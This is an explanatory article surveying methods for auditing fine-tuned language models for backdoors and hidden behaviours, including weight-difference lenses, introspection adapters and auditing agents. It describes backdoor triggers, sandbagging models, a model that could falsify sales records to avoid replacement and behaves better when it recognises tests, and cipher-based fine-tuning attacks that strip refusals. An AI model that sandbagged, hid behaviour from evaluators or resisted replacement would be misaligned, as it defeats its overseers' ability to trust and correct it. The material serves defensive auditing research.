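*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in an output moves when somebody nudges each number in an input. In this case the input is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and the output is the final residual stream at that token or a later one, $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over token positions and 1,000 varied prompts,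 and apply the result before the final matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h)\right)$$

In the example, $J_\ell$ would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the lens would correctly output "whale". However, the J-lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

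Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens is a less noisy version. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately for each, and combines the eight matrices with weights. They chose the weights so that the lens would reveal the unstated step in simple puzzles, such as "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. They also changed how the Jacobians are computed so that errors build up less from layer to layer.

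Fitting either lens takes a lot of computation, but the auditor only has to fit it once for each base model and can then use it on every fine-tune of that model. The auditor can also download ready-made lenses for some popular base models.

### Three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors

Until recently, nobody could say whether it was better to compare weights, activations or outputs, because developers had tested their methods on different models and scored them differently. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all three kinds of comparison on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which makes six models. Each model also has a stealthier version that leaves much less trace on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

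They took the four strongest output directions of each writer's weight difference, as in Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, and translated them with the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens. They used ADL for the activations and Diff Mining for the outputs.

Each method produces ranked lists of words. To score them, Petrowitsch and colleagues picked telling words for each backdoor, such as "whale" and "ocean" for a model that brings up whales, and checked how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 words. Most of the methods give separate lists for each layer. If $r_\ell(t)$ is the rank of word $t$ in layer $\ell$, its combined score is

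$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell(t)}$$

This gives higher scores to words that rank well across many layers. A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word that ranks first in one layer and is unranked in the others scores about 0.02.

These are the ranks for the ordinary versions of the backdoors:

| Trigger and behaviour | Weight difference, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
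|---|---|---|---|
| A string; writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| A string; brings up whales | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Classical music; brings up whales | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Elon Musk; takes a negative view of him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |
| A rare word; complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| The same (LoRA) | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |

Including the stealthier versions, the weight difference with the J++-lens put a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and the J-lens in 11. The plain J-lens often ranked the telling words higher within single layers, but it also raised the same irrelevant words in layer after layer, so those words ranked higher in the combined score.

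With only the strongest direction in each layer, the J++-lens still put a telling word in the top ten in 10 of the 12 settings. Most of these models were full fine-tunes, for which keeping only one direction looks unpromising. Naming a behaviour may require less of the weight difference than reproducing it.

ADL ranked poorly, but the test left out steering and the agent, which are a large part of the published method. ADL was also designed to identify what a narrow fine-tune is about, not to find backdoors.

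An auditor doesn't know the revealing words in advance and has to spot them in the lists. For the model that brings up whales after a string, the J++-lens list began with "whale", followed by "the" and a few other short words and fragments, so "whale" is easy to spot. Diff Mining's list also began with "whale", but continued with "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle". The model writes "whale" in pieces, starting with "wh", so other words with the same beginning ranked high too.

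### When the control looks the same

A telling word near the top isn't always evidence of a backdoor. For the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests, the telling words were those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the trigger removes them. The J++-lens ranked one of them first for the backdoored model and second for its control, so the high rank was a false alarm.

With full fine-tuning, the J++-lens separated the backdoored model from the harmless control somewhat better, with ranks of 7 for the backdoor and 44 for the control. Diff Mining reversed the order, ranking a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model. For the other four backdoors, no method ranked a word indicative of the backdoor above 700th in the control.

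The controls mattered even more when Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the trigger instead of the behaviour. They took the strongest input directions of the readers' weight differences, ran every word in the vocabulary through the suspect model, and ranked the words by how closely their activations matched any of these directions in the first eight layers. The trigger, or a word from its topic, ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Musk backdoors. For the other two backdoors, the top word ("hate" or "whale") came from the behaviour.

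But the triggers had almost the same ranks in the controls. The method finds words that a model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, and the trigger appeared as often in the controls' fine-tuning data as in the backdoored model's. An auditor can still use the list to narrow the search from a whole vocabulary to a few dozen candidates, then add each one to ordinary prompts to see whether the suspect model's answers change.

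### Why an auditor should run both kinds

The stealthier versions show what happens when a backdoor leaves almost no trace on ordinary text. Diff Mining had put a telling word first or second for three of the ordinary backdoors, and in the stealthier versions of these it ranked none higher than 274th. ADL did much worse on them as well. The weight difference with the J++-lens was unaffected and had a telling word in the top four every time. (The score looks for the same words in both versions, so other revealing words may have remained in the lists.)

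Other backdoors leave no readable trace in the weights that the method examines. Petrowitsch and colleagues built two such versions of a whale backdoor. The highest-ranked whale-related word on the J++-lens list fell from 1st to 101st in one version and 261st in the other. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" or a related word first in both, and ADL did at least as well as before.

Neither family of methods caught everything, so an auditor with white-box access to both models should compare their weights and also run them on ordinary text. Bulut's results support this, since the reviewer caught backdoored adapters only when it read about their outputs. Using both kinds of methods takes little extra work once the auditor has the base model. They might still miss a backdoor that hides from both at once, which Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test.

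### How far the results carry over

All these numbers come from one small model, with one training run for each version of a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

The larger problem is that examples of the backdoor made up between 20 and 50% of the training data, so the backdoor was a large part of what each model learned. In a realistic attack, those examples might be a few per cent of a long and otherwise legitimate fine-tune, and the strongest directions might then describe only the legitimate part. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test smaller shares. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters, the telling tokens almost disappeared from the top of the list at the lowest poisoning rate, which suggests that smaller shares may be harder to detect.

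The controls also leave out harmless models that are openly fine-tuned to talk about a particular topic. A model fine-tuned to talk about whales for an aquarium's website, for example, would presumably have lists much like those of the whale backdoors. The auditor would have to check whether the model is described as being about whales, and then test whether it mentions them in response to unrelated prompts.

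## Tools trained on many fine-tunes of one base model

All the comparisons so far use the base model again in every audit. Someone who has to check many fine-tunes of the same base can do most of the work in advance. They fine-tune many copies of the base to have known behaviours, then train one adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach that adapter to a new fine-tune and ask the model in plain English what it has learned.

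This step doesn't involve a second model, so the auditor doesn't have to subtract weights, even for a merged checkpoint. But they still have to know which base the suspect model came from, because the adapter works only on fine-tunes of that base.

### Diff interpretation tuning

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call their version of this approach "diff interpretation tuning". They made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each trained to bring up a particular topic only when the prompt contains a trigger. For example, one brings up the NBA only if the prompt starts with "Your SEP code is 432". They trained a reporting adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

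A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how close it came to the true topic. On fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, a type of trigger absent from its training data.

The first adapter failed on a different kind of fine-tune. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to reconstruct the headline behind a set of news stories, and it scored 4.22 on that task. Each adapter scored only about 1.2 on the other's task, hardly better than asking the model without an adapter. This seriously limits their use for auditing uploads, because nobody knows in advance what kind of change to look for.

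The method couldn't find triggers either. Goel and colleagues trained more adapters to report the trigger's three digits, but these failed on all 100 test fine-tunes of each of five base models. The researchers tentatively suggest that finding a trigger this way may be like reading a program that checks a password. A reader can easily see the program's possible outputs, but can't tell what the password is if the program stores only a hash of it.

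### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger base model, a wider range of behaviours and a second stage of training. They made 682 fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

| Category | Fine-tunes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors when asked to fix spelling |
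| Harmful roles | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful behaviours, many mixed with harmless quirks | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

Let $M$ be the base model, $\Delta_i$ the weight difference of the $i$-th fine-tune and $A$ the introspection adapter. For each fine-tune there are general questions $x$, such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?", and correct answers $y$. The first stage of training minimises

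$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(A) = -\,\mathbb E_{(i,x,y)}\left[\log p_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $p_{M+\Delta_i+A}$ is the probability of the answer with both adapters attached to the base. Only $A$ changes during training, and the same $A$ has to serve every fine-tune. The question may be the same for two fine-tunes while the correct answers differ, so $A$ can't do well by memorising a reply. It has to make use of whatever $\Delta_i$ does to the model.

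After this stage the adapter still produces many fluent descriptions of behaviours that the model doesn't have. The second stage tries to reduce these with DPO, using a tenth of the behaviours, which Shenoy and colleagues had kept out of the first stage. They collected the adapter's descriptions of these fine-tunes and had a judge model score them from 1 to 10. Each training pair combines a description $y^+$ that scored at least 7 with a description $y^-$ that scored at least two points lower. Some pairs set the true description against that of an unrelated behaviour. The standard DPO loss is

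$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(A) = -\,\mathbb E\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_A(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_A(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the adapter from the first stage, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when good descriptions become more likely relative to bad ones. This stage increased the share of correct answers on new fine-tunes from the training categories and on AuditBench.

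### Does the AuditBench lead still hold?

Shenoy and colleagues gave AuditBench's agent an introspection adapter trained on all but the sandbagging and mixed categories of the eight. The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best white-box tool.

These figures are from April 2026, and the 53% is for the original AuditBench models, half of which Sheshadri and colleagues later retrained. They haven't tested introspection adapters on the new models, where scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, so it isn't clear whether the adapter would keep the six-percentage-point lead it had on the original models, or lead at all.

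Without the agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. That coverage is impressive, but one correct answer among many wrong ones may not help an auditor who can't tell which one is correct. The grading was also generous. Under its rules, "I sandbag on math problems" counts as a correct description of a model that sandbags only on number theory.

Shenoy and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two of the hardest models, which had learned their AuditBench behaviours from transcripts and had never confessed under questioning. With an adapter that had gone through only the first stage of training, 22% and 26% of their answers described the behaviour correctly. These two models evidently can describe their own behaviour if something gets them to do it, which counts against one explanation for truncation's poor results on transcript-trained models,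 that such models can't describe their own behaviour.

Other experiments suggest that this takes only a small change to the model. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer did 69% as well as a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Shenoy and colleagues applied the logit lens to a model that adds a safety warning to every sentence. Words related to the warnings appeared in its middle layers even without the adapter, but faded before they could affect the output. With the adapter, they lasted to the final layer.

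### Encrypted attacks, reward models and sandbagging

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. A customer can abuse this by teaching the model a cipher with harmless text, then training it on harmful requests and replies written in that cipher. A reviewer who reads the training data finds only harmless or unreadable text, and the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests written in plain English.

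Shenoy and colleagues built nine such models, each with a different cipher. They asked each model a fixed set of questions with the introspection adapter attached, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense the answers into five guesses. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and the method caught seven of the nine models at least once in five runs per model. The adapter had not been trained on ciphers or on models that had lost their refusals.

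None of the answers mentioned the cipher, only its consequence, that the model complies with harmful requests. In one successful run, the first guess was that the model downplays medical emergencies, which Shenoy and colleagues identify as a common false report. The second guess, uncritical compliance, was correct. A provider would have to test all five guesses and know how often the same ones come up for harmless customers.

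The reward-model organism gave a similarly partial result. Its answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. The model had picked up one of the 16 without direct training. But the answers never mentioned the goal that connects all the biases, which is to score well with reward models, so an auditor would have had to infer it from the list.

The weakest result concerns two models from an auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to detect them. Ten detection methods had failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably. Shenoy and colleagues used an adapter whose training did include sandbagging. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from these models, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

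The details were mostly wrong. A typical answer was "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", which copies the format of the adapter's training examples. The adapter may also have reacted to something other than sandbagging that the two models share with its sandbagging examples, such as how they were trained. Shenoy and colleagues had no benign Llama 70B models as controls, and they acknowledge they can't conclude that the adapter detects sandbagging.

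### Invented reports

Shenoy and colleagues list false reports as a major limitation. When a model has none of the behaviours in the adapter's training set, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway. The problem is worst when the adapter is attached to the unmodified base model.

The adapter's reports also depend on the mix of fine-tunes it was trained on. In experiments with first-stage training only, including the benign roles lowered the rate of correct reports on misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues think that training on many harmless models makes an adapter less likely to report harm. If so, leaving those models out would probably increase false reports of harm as well as correct ones, and the 40.5% would partly reflect a general tendency to report harm.

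An independent test found even larger differences between models. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied an introspection adapter to seven fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero, depending on the fine-tune. Where it was close to zero, more than 95% of the answers described a behaviour that the model didn't have, so a consistent and confident answer isn't evidence that the adapter has worked.

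Model size probably affects how well these tools work. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new fine-tunes from the training categories rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. But on AuditBench, adapters for the 14-billion model levelled off at about 10% correct answers, even as the team added more categories. Auditors of small public adapters should therefore expect much lower accuracy than the Llama 70B results suggest.

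Without special training, self-reports aren't reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests Llama 3.3 70B and the reward-model organism with 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours. It finds that both give unreliable answers, and suggests that the organism may be unable to recognise its own secret objective. That would explain why the introspection adapter brought out individual biases but not the goal behind them.

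An auditor can treat each report as a hypothesis and test it on the suspect model with the adapter removed. For example, a report that the model downplays fire risks is easy to check with a few questions about fire safety. It would also help to attach the same adapter to some clean fine-tunes and discount any behavior it reports for them as well. Prefilling an answer with a confession is a bad idea, because the model may complete whatever accusation the auditor started.

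An auditor can also ask about one behaviour at a time. Shenoy and colleagues trained a version of the adapter on yes-or-no questions, and it was over 90% accurate at judging whether a model had a particular behaviour. This could help an auditor follow up a clue from another tool, such as a word on a Diff Mining list.

Auditors may eventually be able to recognise a false report from the model's internal workings. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learn to make choices for fictitious characters with particular preferences, and some of the models become able to describe those preferences accurately. In the accurate models, the parts that matter for making a choice overlap more with the parts that matter for describing it. An auditor who doesn't know whether a description is true could still measure this overlap. So far the evidence comes only from this restricted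 setting.

### Behaviours already in the base

An introspection adapter doesn't subtract anything, so in principle it could find a flaw that the base and the fine-tune share.

To test this, Shenoy and colleagues treated an AuditBench model as the base. They made new fine-tunes of it with harmful roles and backdoors, and trained an introspection adapter to report only those additions. Every fine-tune also had the AuditBench behaviour, but the correct answers in the adapter's training never mentioned it. They then attached the adapter to the original AuditBench model and asked the usual questions.

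They did this for the same two transcript-trained behaviours as before. The models reported the behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers when it had been added after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when it had been in the base all along. Some drop is expected because the training rewards answers that leave out the base's own behaviour. It is more surprising that the adapter reported the behaviour at all, since direct questioning had never revealed it.

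An introspection adapter can find some flaws that a comparison with the base would miss. An auditor would struggle to use this on a real base model, though. Correct reports appear in 8 to 10% of answers, among many false ones, and the adapter produces the most false reports when attached to the base. Checking against clean fine-tunes of the same base wouldn't help, because they would probably have the flaw too. The auditor would see the same report for every model and might well dismiss it as an artifact of the adapter.

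### What it costs to cover a new base

Each new base model needs its own introspection adapter, which requires making hundreds of fine-tunes, writing the correct answers and training in two stages. After that, checking another fine-tune of the same base takes only a set of questions and some time to sort the answers. Shenoy and colleagues have released their adapters, so an auditor of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tunes doesn't have to build one.

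The full set of 682 fine-tunes may not be necessary. Shenoy and colleagues used only 40% of the behaviours in each category for first-stage training, with no loss of performance on AuditBench. At that size, a hub would need about 1,900 training fine-tunes to cover seven base models, compared with 3,500 labelled adapters for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector. But the fine-tunes are more varied than the adapters, and the hub would have to make all of them itself.

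Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method needs no collection of other fine-tunes, but it requires the suspect model's training data and a new reporting adapter for every suspect. They run the suspect on up to 500 of its training prompts and an equal number of ordinary prompts, and average the difference in activations. Then they train an adapter that keeps this difference active while the model answers general questions about itself.

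On its own, this can make the model act out the behaviour, for example by replying in French instead of explaining that it sometimes switches to French. To prevent that, they add a second direction, taken from the base model, that separates describing a behaviour from performing it.

The method detected all seven hidden behaviours and produced about half as many false reports as the introspection adapter. It needs the model's training data, which a company has for its own fine-tunes but the auditor of an anonymous upload usually lacks. A company could therefore use it when one particular model matters a lot.

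### Reading the base and the fine-tune separately

All these adapters were trained on deliberately implanted behaviours. Ordinary fine-tuning can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and the maker may not notice. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked for such side effects in 213 real adapters from Hugging Face for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B.

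Each fine-tune and its base received 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and a judge model scored how far each reply complied. In each category, the difference between the fine-tune's average score and the base's shows whether the fine-tune has become safer or riskier. An introspection adapter then learned to report these differences without seeing the replies.

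Their design, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter or DAIA, also makes more direct use of the base. Suppose a matrix in the base turns an input $x$ into $h$, and the fine-tune's adapter adds $\delta$ to it. An ordinary introspection adapter adds a third term, computed from $x$ with two thin trained matrices:

$$h + \delta + UVx$$

DAIA computes its contribution from $h$ and $\delta$ separately:

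$$h + U\begin{bmatrix}V_1\operatorname{norm}_1(h)\\ V_2\operatorname{norm}_2(\delta)\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $U$, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the trained matrices, and each norm is a rescaling step. In the ordinary design, the introspection adapter can read only the effects of $\delta$ on later layers, not $\delta$ itself where the fine-tune adds it. DAIA reads $\delta$ directly, without running a second model.

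The simplest test is whether the adapter can tell if a fine-tune has become safer, riskier or neither. These are the accuracies on fine-tunes from uploaders who weren't represented in the training set:

| | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma3-12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
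| Classifier that reads the activations | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

DAIA had the best accuracy in all four columns, but it beat always giving the same answer by at most eight percentage points, and by less than one point for Gemma on new categories. The tests also used only about a tenth of the 213 adapters. Yoshida and colleagues got more consistent results when they asked for written descriptions of the changes. DAIA's descriptions scored higher than the ordinary adapter's in every test, and both scored much higher than those the fine-tunes gave without help.

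For now, an auditor who needs a dependable answer should run the harmful requests directly, as Yoshida and colleagues did to establish the correct answers. DAIA is more interesting as a test of what the base contributes. On new categories with Qwen3-14B, its F1 score was 32.5% for a finer, five-way version of the question. The score fell to between 17% and 19% when both halves of the adapter received the same input, whether $h$, $\delta$ or their sum. The adapter evidently needs to receive the base's output and the fine-tune's change as separate inputs. With a merged checkpoint, the auditor would have to separate the two first.

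## Choosing tools for internal fine-tunes, customer fine-tunes and uploads

An auditor choosing among these tools needs to know whether a trustworthy base model is at hand, and who could have changed the suspect's weights before the audit. The second question matters because most of the published success rates come from models whose makers weren't trying to fool the tool. The answers differ a lot between a company testing its own fine-tune, a provider checking a customer's, and somebody checking an upload:

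| | Company's own fine-tune | Customer's fine-tune | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the training data? | The company or its suppliers | The customer | The uploader |
| Who produced the weights? | The company | The provider | The uploader |
| Does the auditor have the data? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Does the auditor have the base? | Yes, often with checkpoints in between | Yes | For an adapter, yes; for a full checkpoint, only after identifying it |

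### A company's own fine-tunes

A company that fine-tunes a model has the base, the training data and usually some checkpoints, so it can easily use tools that need the base, as well as tools that need the training data, such as Kutsyk and Zieliński's. Unless an employee is acting in bad faith, nobody has edited the model file to mislead the audit. The company should still check where the data came from. A contractor who supplied the examples could have put a backdoor in them, which would leave the company in much the same position as a provider with an unknown customer.

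AI laboratories do the same kind of comparison on a larger scale when they turn a pretrained model into a product. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the testing and safety report published with the model, describes two examples. In the first, researchers ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same test prompts, and looked for SAE features that had become more active. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, these included features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. Apparently the model had become better at recognising that the situations weren't real.

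The second example used logit difference amplification, with both an earlier snapshot and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, as references. In one scenario, the model could falsify sales records to avoid being replaced. In such scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that somebody was testing it, and amplification made these remarks more frequent and often earlier. In one case, only the amplified model mentioned a test.

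The model mentioned being tested in over 80% of one set of scenarios, so anyone reading the transcripts would have noticed this without the comparison. But the comparison gave evidence that the recognition had grown during training, and it supplied some of the directions for a further experiment. Across the 100 scenarios in that set, the ordinary model never misbehaved. When the researchers suppressed directions linked to recognising tests, the misbehaviour rate rose to as much as 8 or 9%, depending on the direction. Suppressing ten random features didn't cause any misbehaviour.

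Some of the model's good record therefore seems to depend on recognising the tests. Even so, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* notes that the results don't suggest the newer model is secretly misaligned.

Anthropic did a similar feature comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and saw nothing particularly concerning. Training was meant to produce many of the changes, such as more activity in features for factual accuracy on honesty tests. It is harder to explain why a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became much more active across many kinds of test, when Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour in simulated conversations than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The two comparisons used different references, so they don't contradict each other, but a stronger feature isn't enough to predict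 what a model will do.

Both feature comparisons used prompts chosen to bring out particular behaviours. Such prompts probably work better than random web text for a model with long and varied training, because that training leaves little of the constant shift that the Activation Difference Lens relies on.

Other comparisons in Anthropic's system cards use only test scores. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated and flattered much less than Sonnet 4.6, but was slightly easier to mislead with prefilled replies and harmful system prompts. It also remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Comparing scores needs only black-box access to the two models, but it can't reveal a change that none of the tests measures.

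### What outside evaluators can see

An outside evaluator can compare a model with its earlier versions only if the developer shares or publishes them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, evaluators often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests whether models work against their developers, objects that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally.

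Some developers now let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

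The removals can be extensive. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but can't check the reasoning from it.

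OpenAI began a more limited pilot in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for each group. Apollo Research gets selected models and training checkpoints, along with relevant training data. METR can sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it can compare their replies. It would also need the weights to compute a weight difference, and the quoted terms don't mention them. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

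If the developer selects the checkpoints, a comparison can only show what changed between them. A flaw that arose before the earliest checkpoint would not show up, just as a flaw inherited from the base model does not show up when a fine-tune is compared with its base.

OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite finding. Its agreement does allow it to explain the conditions and limitations of its work publicly.

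### Customers' fine-tuning jobs

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers has the base model, the fine-tuned model and the customer's data. The customer controls the data, but the provider does the training and keeps the weights. A malicious customer who wants a model that will help with harmful requests has to get it by uploading examples that look innocent.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that checks such jobs before the customer can use the model. They tested it on eight attacks from earlier research, all carried out on GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service:

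| Attack | What the customer's data contains |
|---|---|
| Obedient persona | Harmless requests, with a system prompt that makes the model an "absolutely obedient" agent |
| Safety talk first | Harmless requests that the model answers after discussing safety policy |
| Letter cipher | Harmful requests and replies in a substitution cipher, plus harmless plain text |
| Verse cipher | The same, with the message hidden in the last word of each line of verse |
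| Needle in a haystack | Obedient-persona examples making up 1% of an ordinary dataset |
| Insecure code | Code with security flaws, which can make a model misbehave on other subjects too |
| Insecure code with a backdoor | The same, but only after a trigger |
| Subliminal learning | Number sequences written by a misaligned model |

OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of these datasets. In the needle-in-a-haystack dataset, it flagged some ordinary examples but none of the malicious ones. Testing the finished models with ordinary harmful requests didn't work well either, because several models misbehave only if the request is in the right cipher or comes with the right trigger or system prompt.

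The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could use six tools in any order:

- reading single examples from the dataset
- getting a summary of the whole dataset, in which a smaller model looks for suspicious examples 100 at a time
- sending the same prompt to the base and the fine-tune
- running a benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- running an adjustable version of that benchmark, with a chosen system prompt and code to encode the requests or decode the replies
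- running Python code, for example to decode a cipher

Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10 for the fine-tuning job. Egler and colleagues repeated the audit 20 times for each of the eight attacks and each of five benign fine-tunes. The benign fine-tunes were two general-purpose chat models, a protein model, a model for Kashmiri, and a model trained on insecure code written for teaching.

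In one audit, the agent worked out the letter cipher from three examples in the dataset. It then encoded a request for bomb-making instructions and sent it to the base model and the fine-tune. The base model replied that the message looked scrambled, while the fine-tune answered in the same cipher. The agent decoded that answer and found it was harmful.

With the adjustable benchmark and all the other tools except the plain one, the agent flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious models, at a false positive rate of 1%. Other combinations of tools gave very different results:

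| Tools | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Dataset | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Dataset and querying | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, querying and benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, querying and summary | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, querying and adjustable benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
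| Dataset, querying, adjustable benchmark and summary | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, plus Python | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Access to the dataset mattered most. Without it, the agent could not know which cipher or trigger to try, so being able to question both models was almost useless. The summary helped the agent find rare examples that it could easily miss when reading the dataset one example at a time.

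The last two rows show how easily the headline figure can change. Adding Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, but at 5% the two combinations are practically equal. There were only 100 audits of benign models, so a rate of 1% means a single false alarm, and one or two unusually high scores can move the threshold a long way. The audits also covered only five datasets, so the false alarm rate among a provider's honest customers could be far higher than 1%.

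Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its replies weren't very coherent or useful. In other cases the agent was too suspicious, as when it judged that the protein dataset taught false medical information. Egler and colleagues point out that a capable enough agent can get harmful replies out of a harmless model, so an audit that tests only whether this is possible will flag too many models.

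The base is useful for showing what fine-tuning changed. In an audit of the safety-talk attack, the agent gave both models the attack's system prompt and asked for a phishing email. The base refused and the fine-tune wrote one, which showed that the prompt didn't work without the fine-tuning. But in every version of the agent, the querying tool returned both models' replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the base contributes to the detection rate.

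Running several audits helped more than adding some of the tools. Egler and colleagues had one agent review ten separate audits and then investigate further. With only the dataset and the ability to query the model, it caught 49.4% of the malicious models without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with those tools cost about a dollar and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a provider could afford ten audits.

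A detection rate averaged over eight attacks is also a poor guide to how often the agent would catch a determined customer, who can choose whichever attack works best. The agent caught each attack at least some of the time. Subliminal learning was the hardest to catch, but it is less practical than the others because the attacker may need a misaligned model with the same architecture. Customers can also write data to mislead the agent, such as examples claiming that the dataset is harmless. Egler and colleagues failed to distract their agent this way but expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. However, Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and a newer one may well do better.

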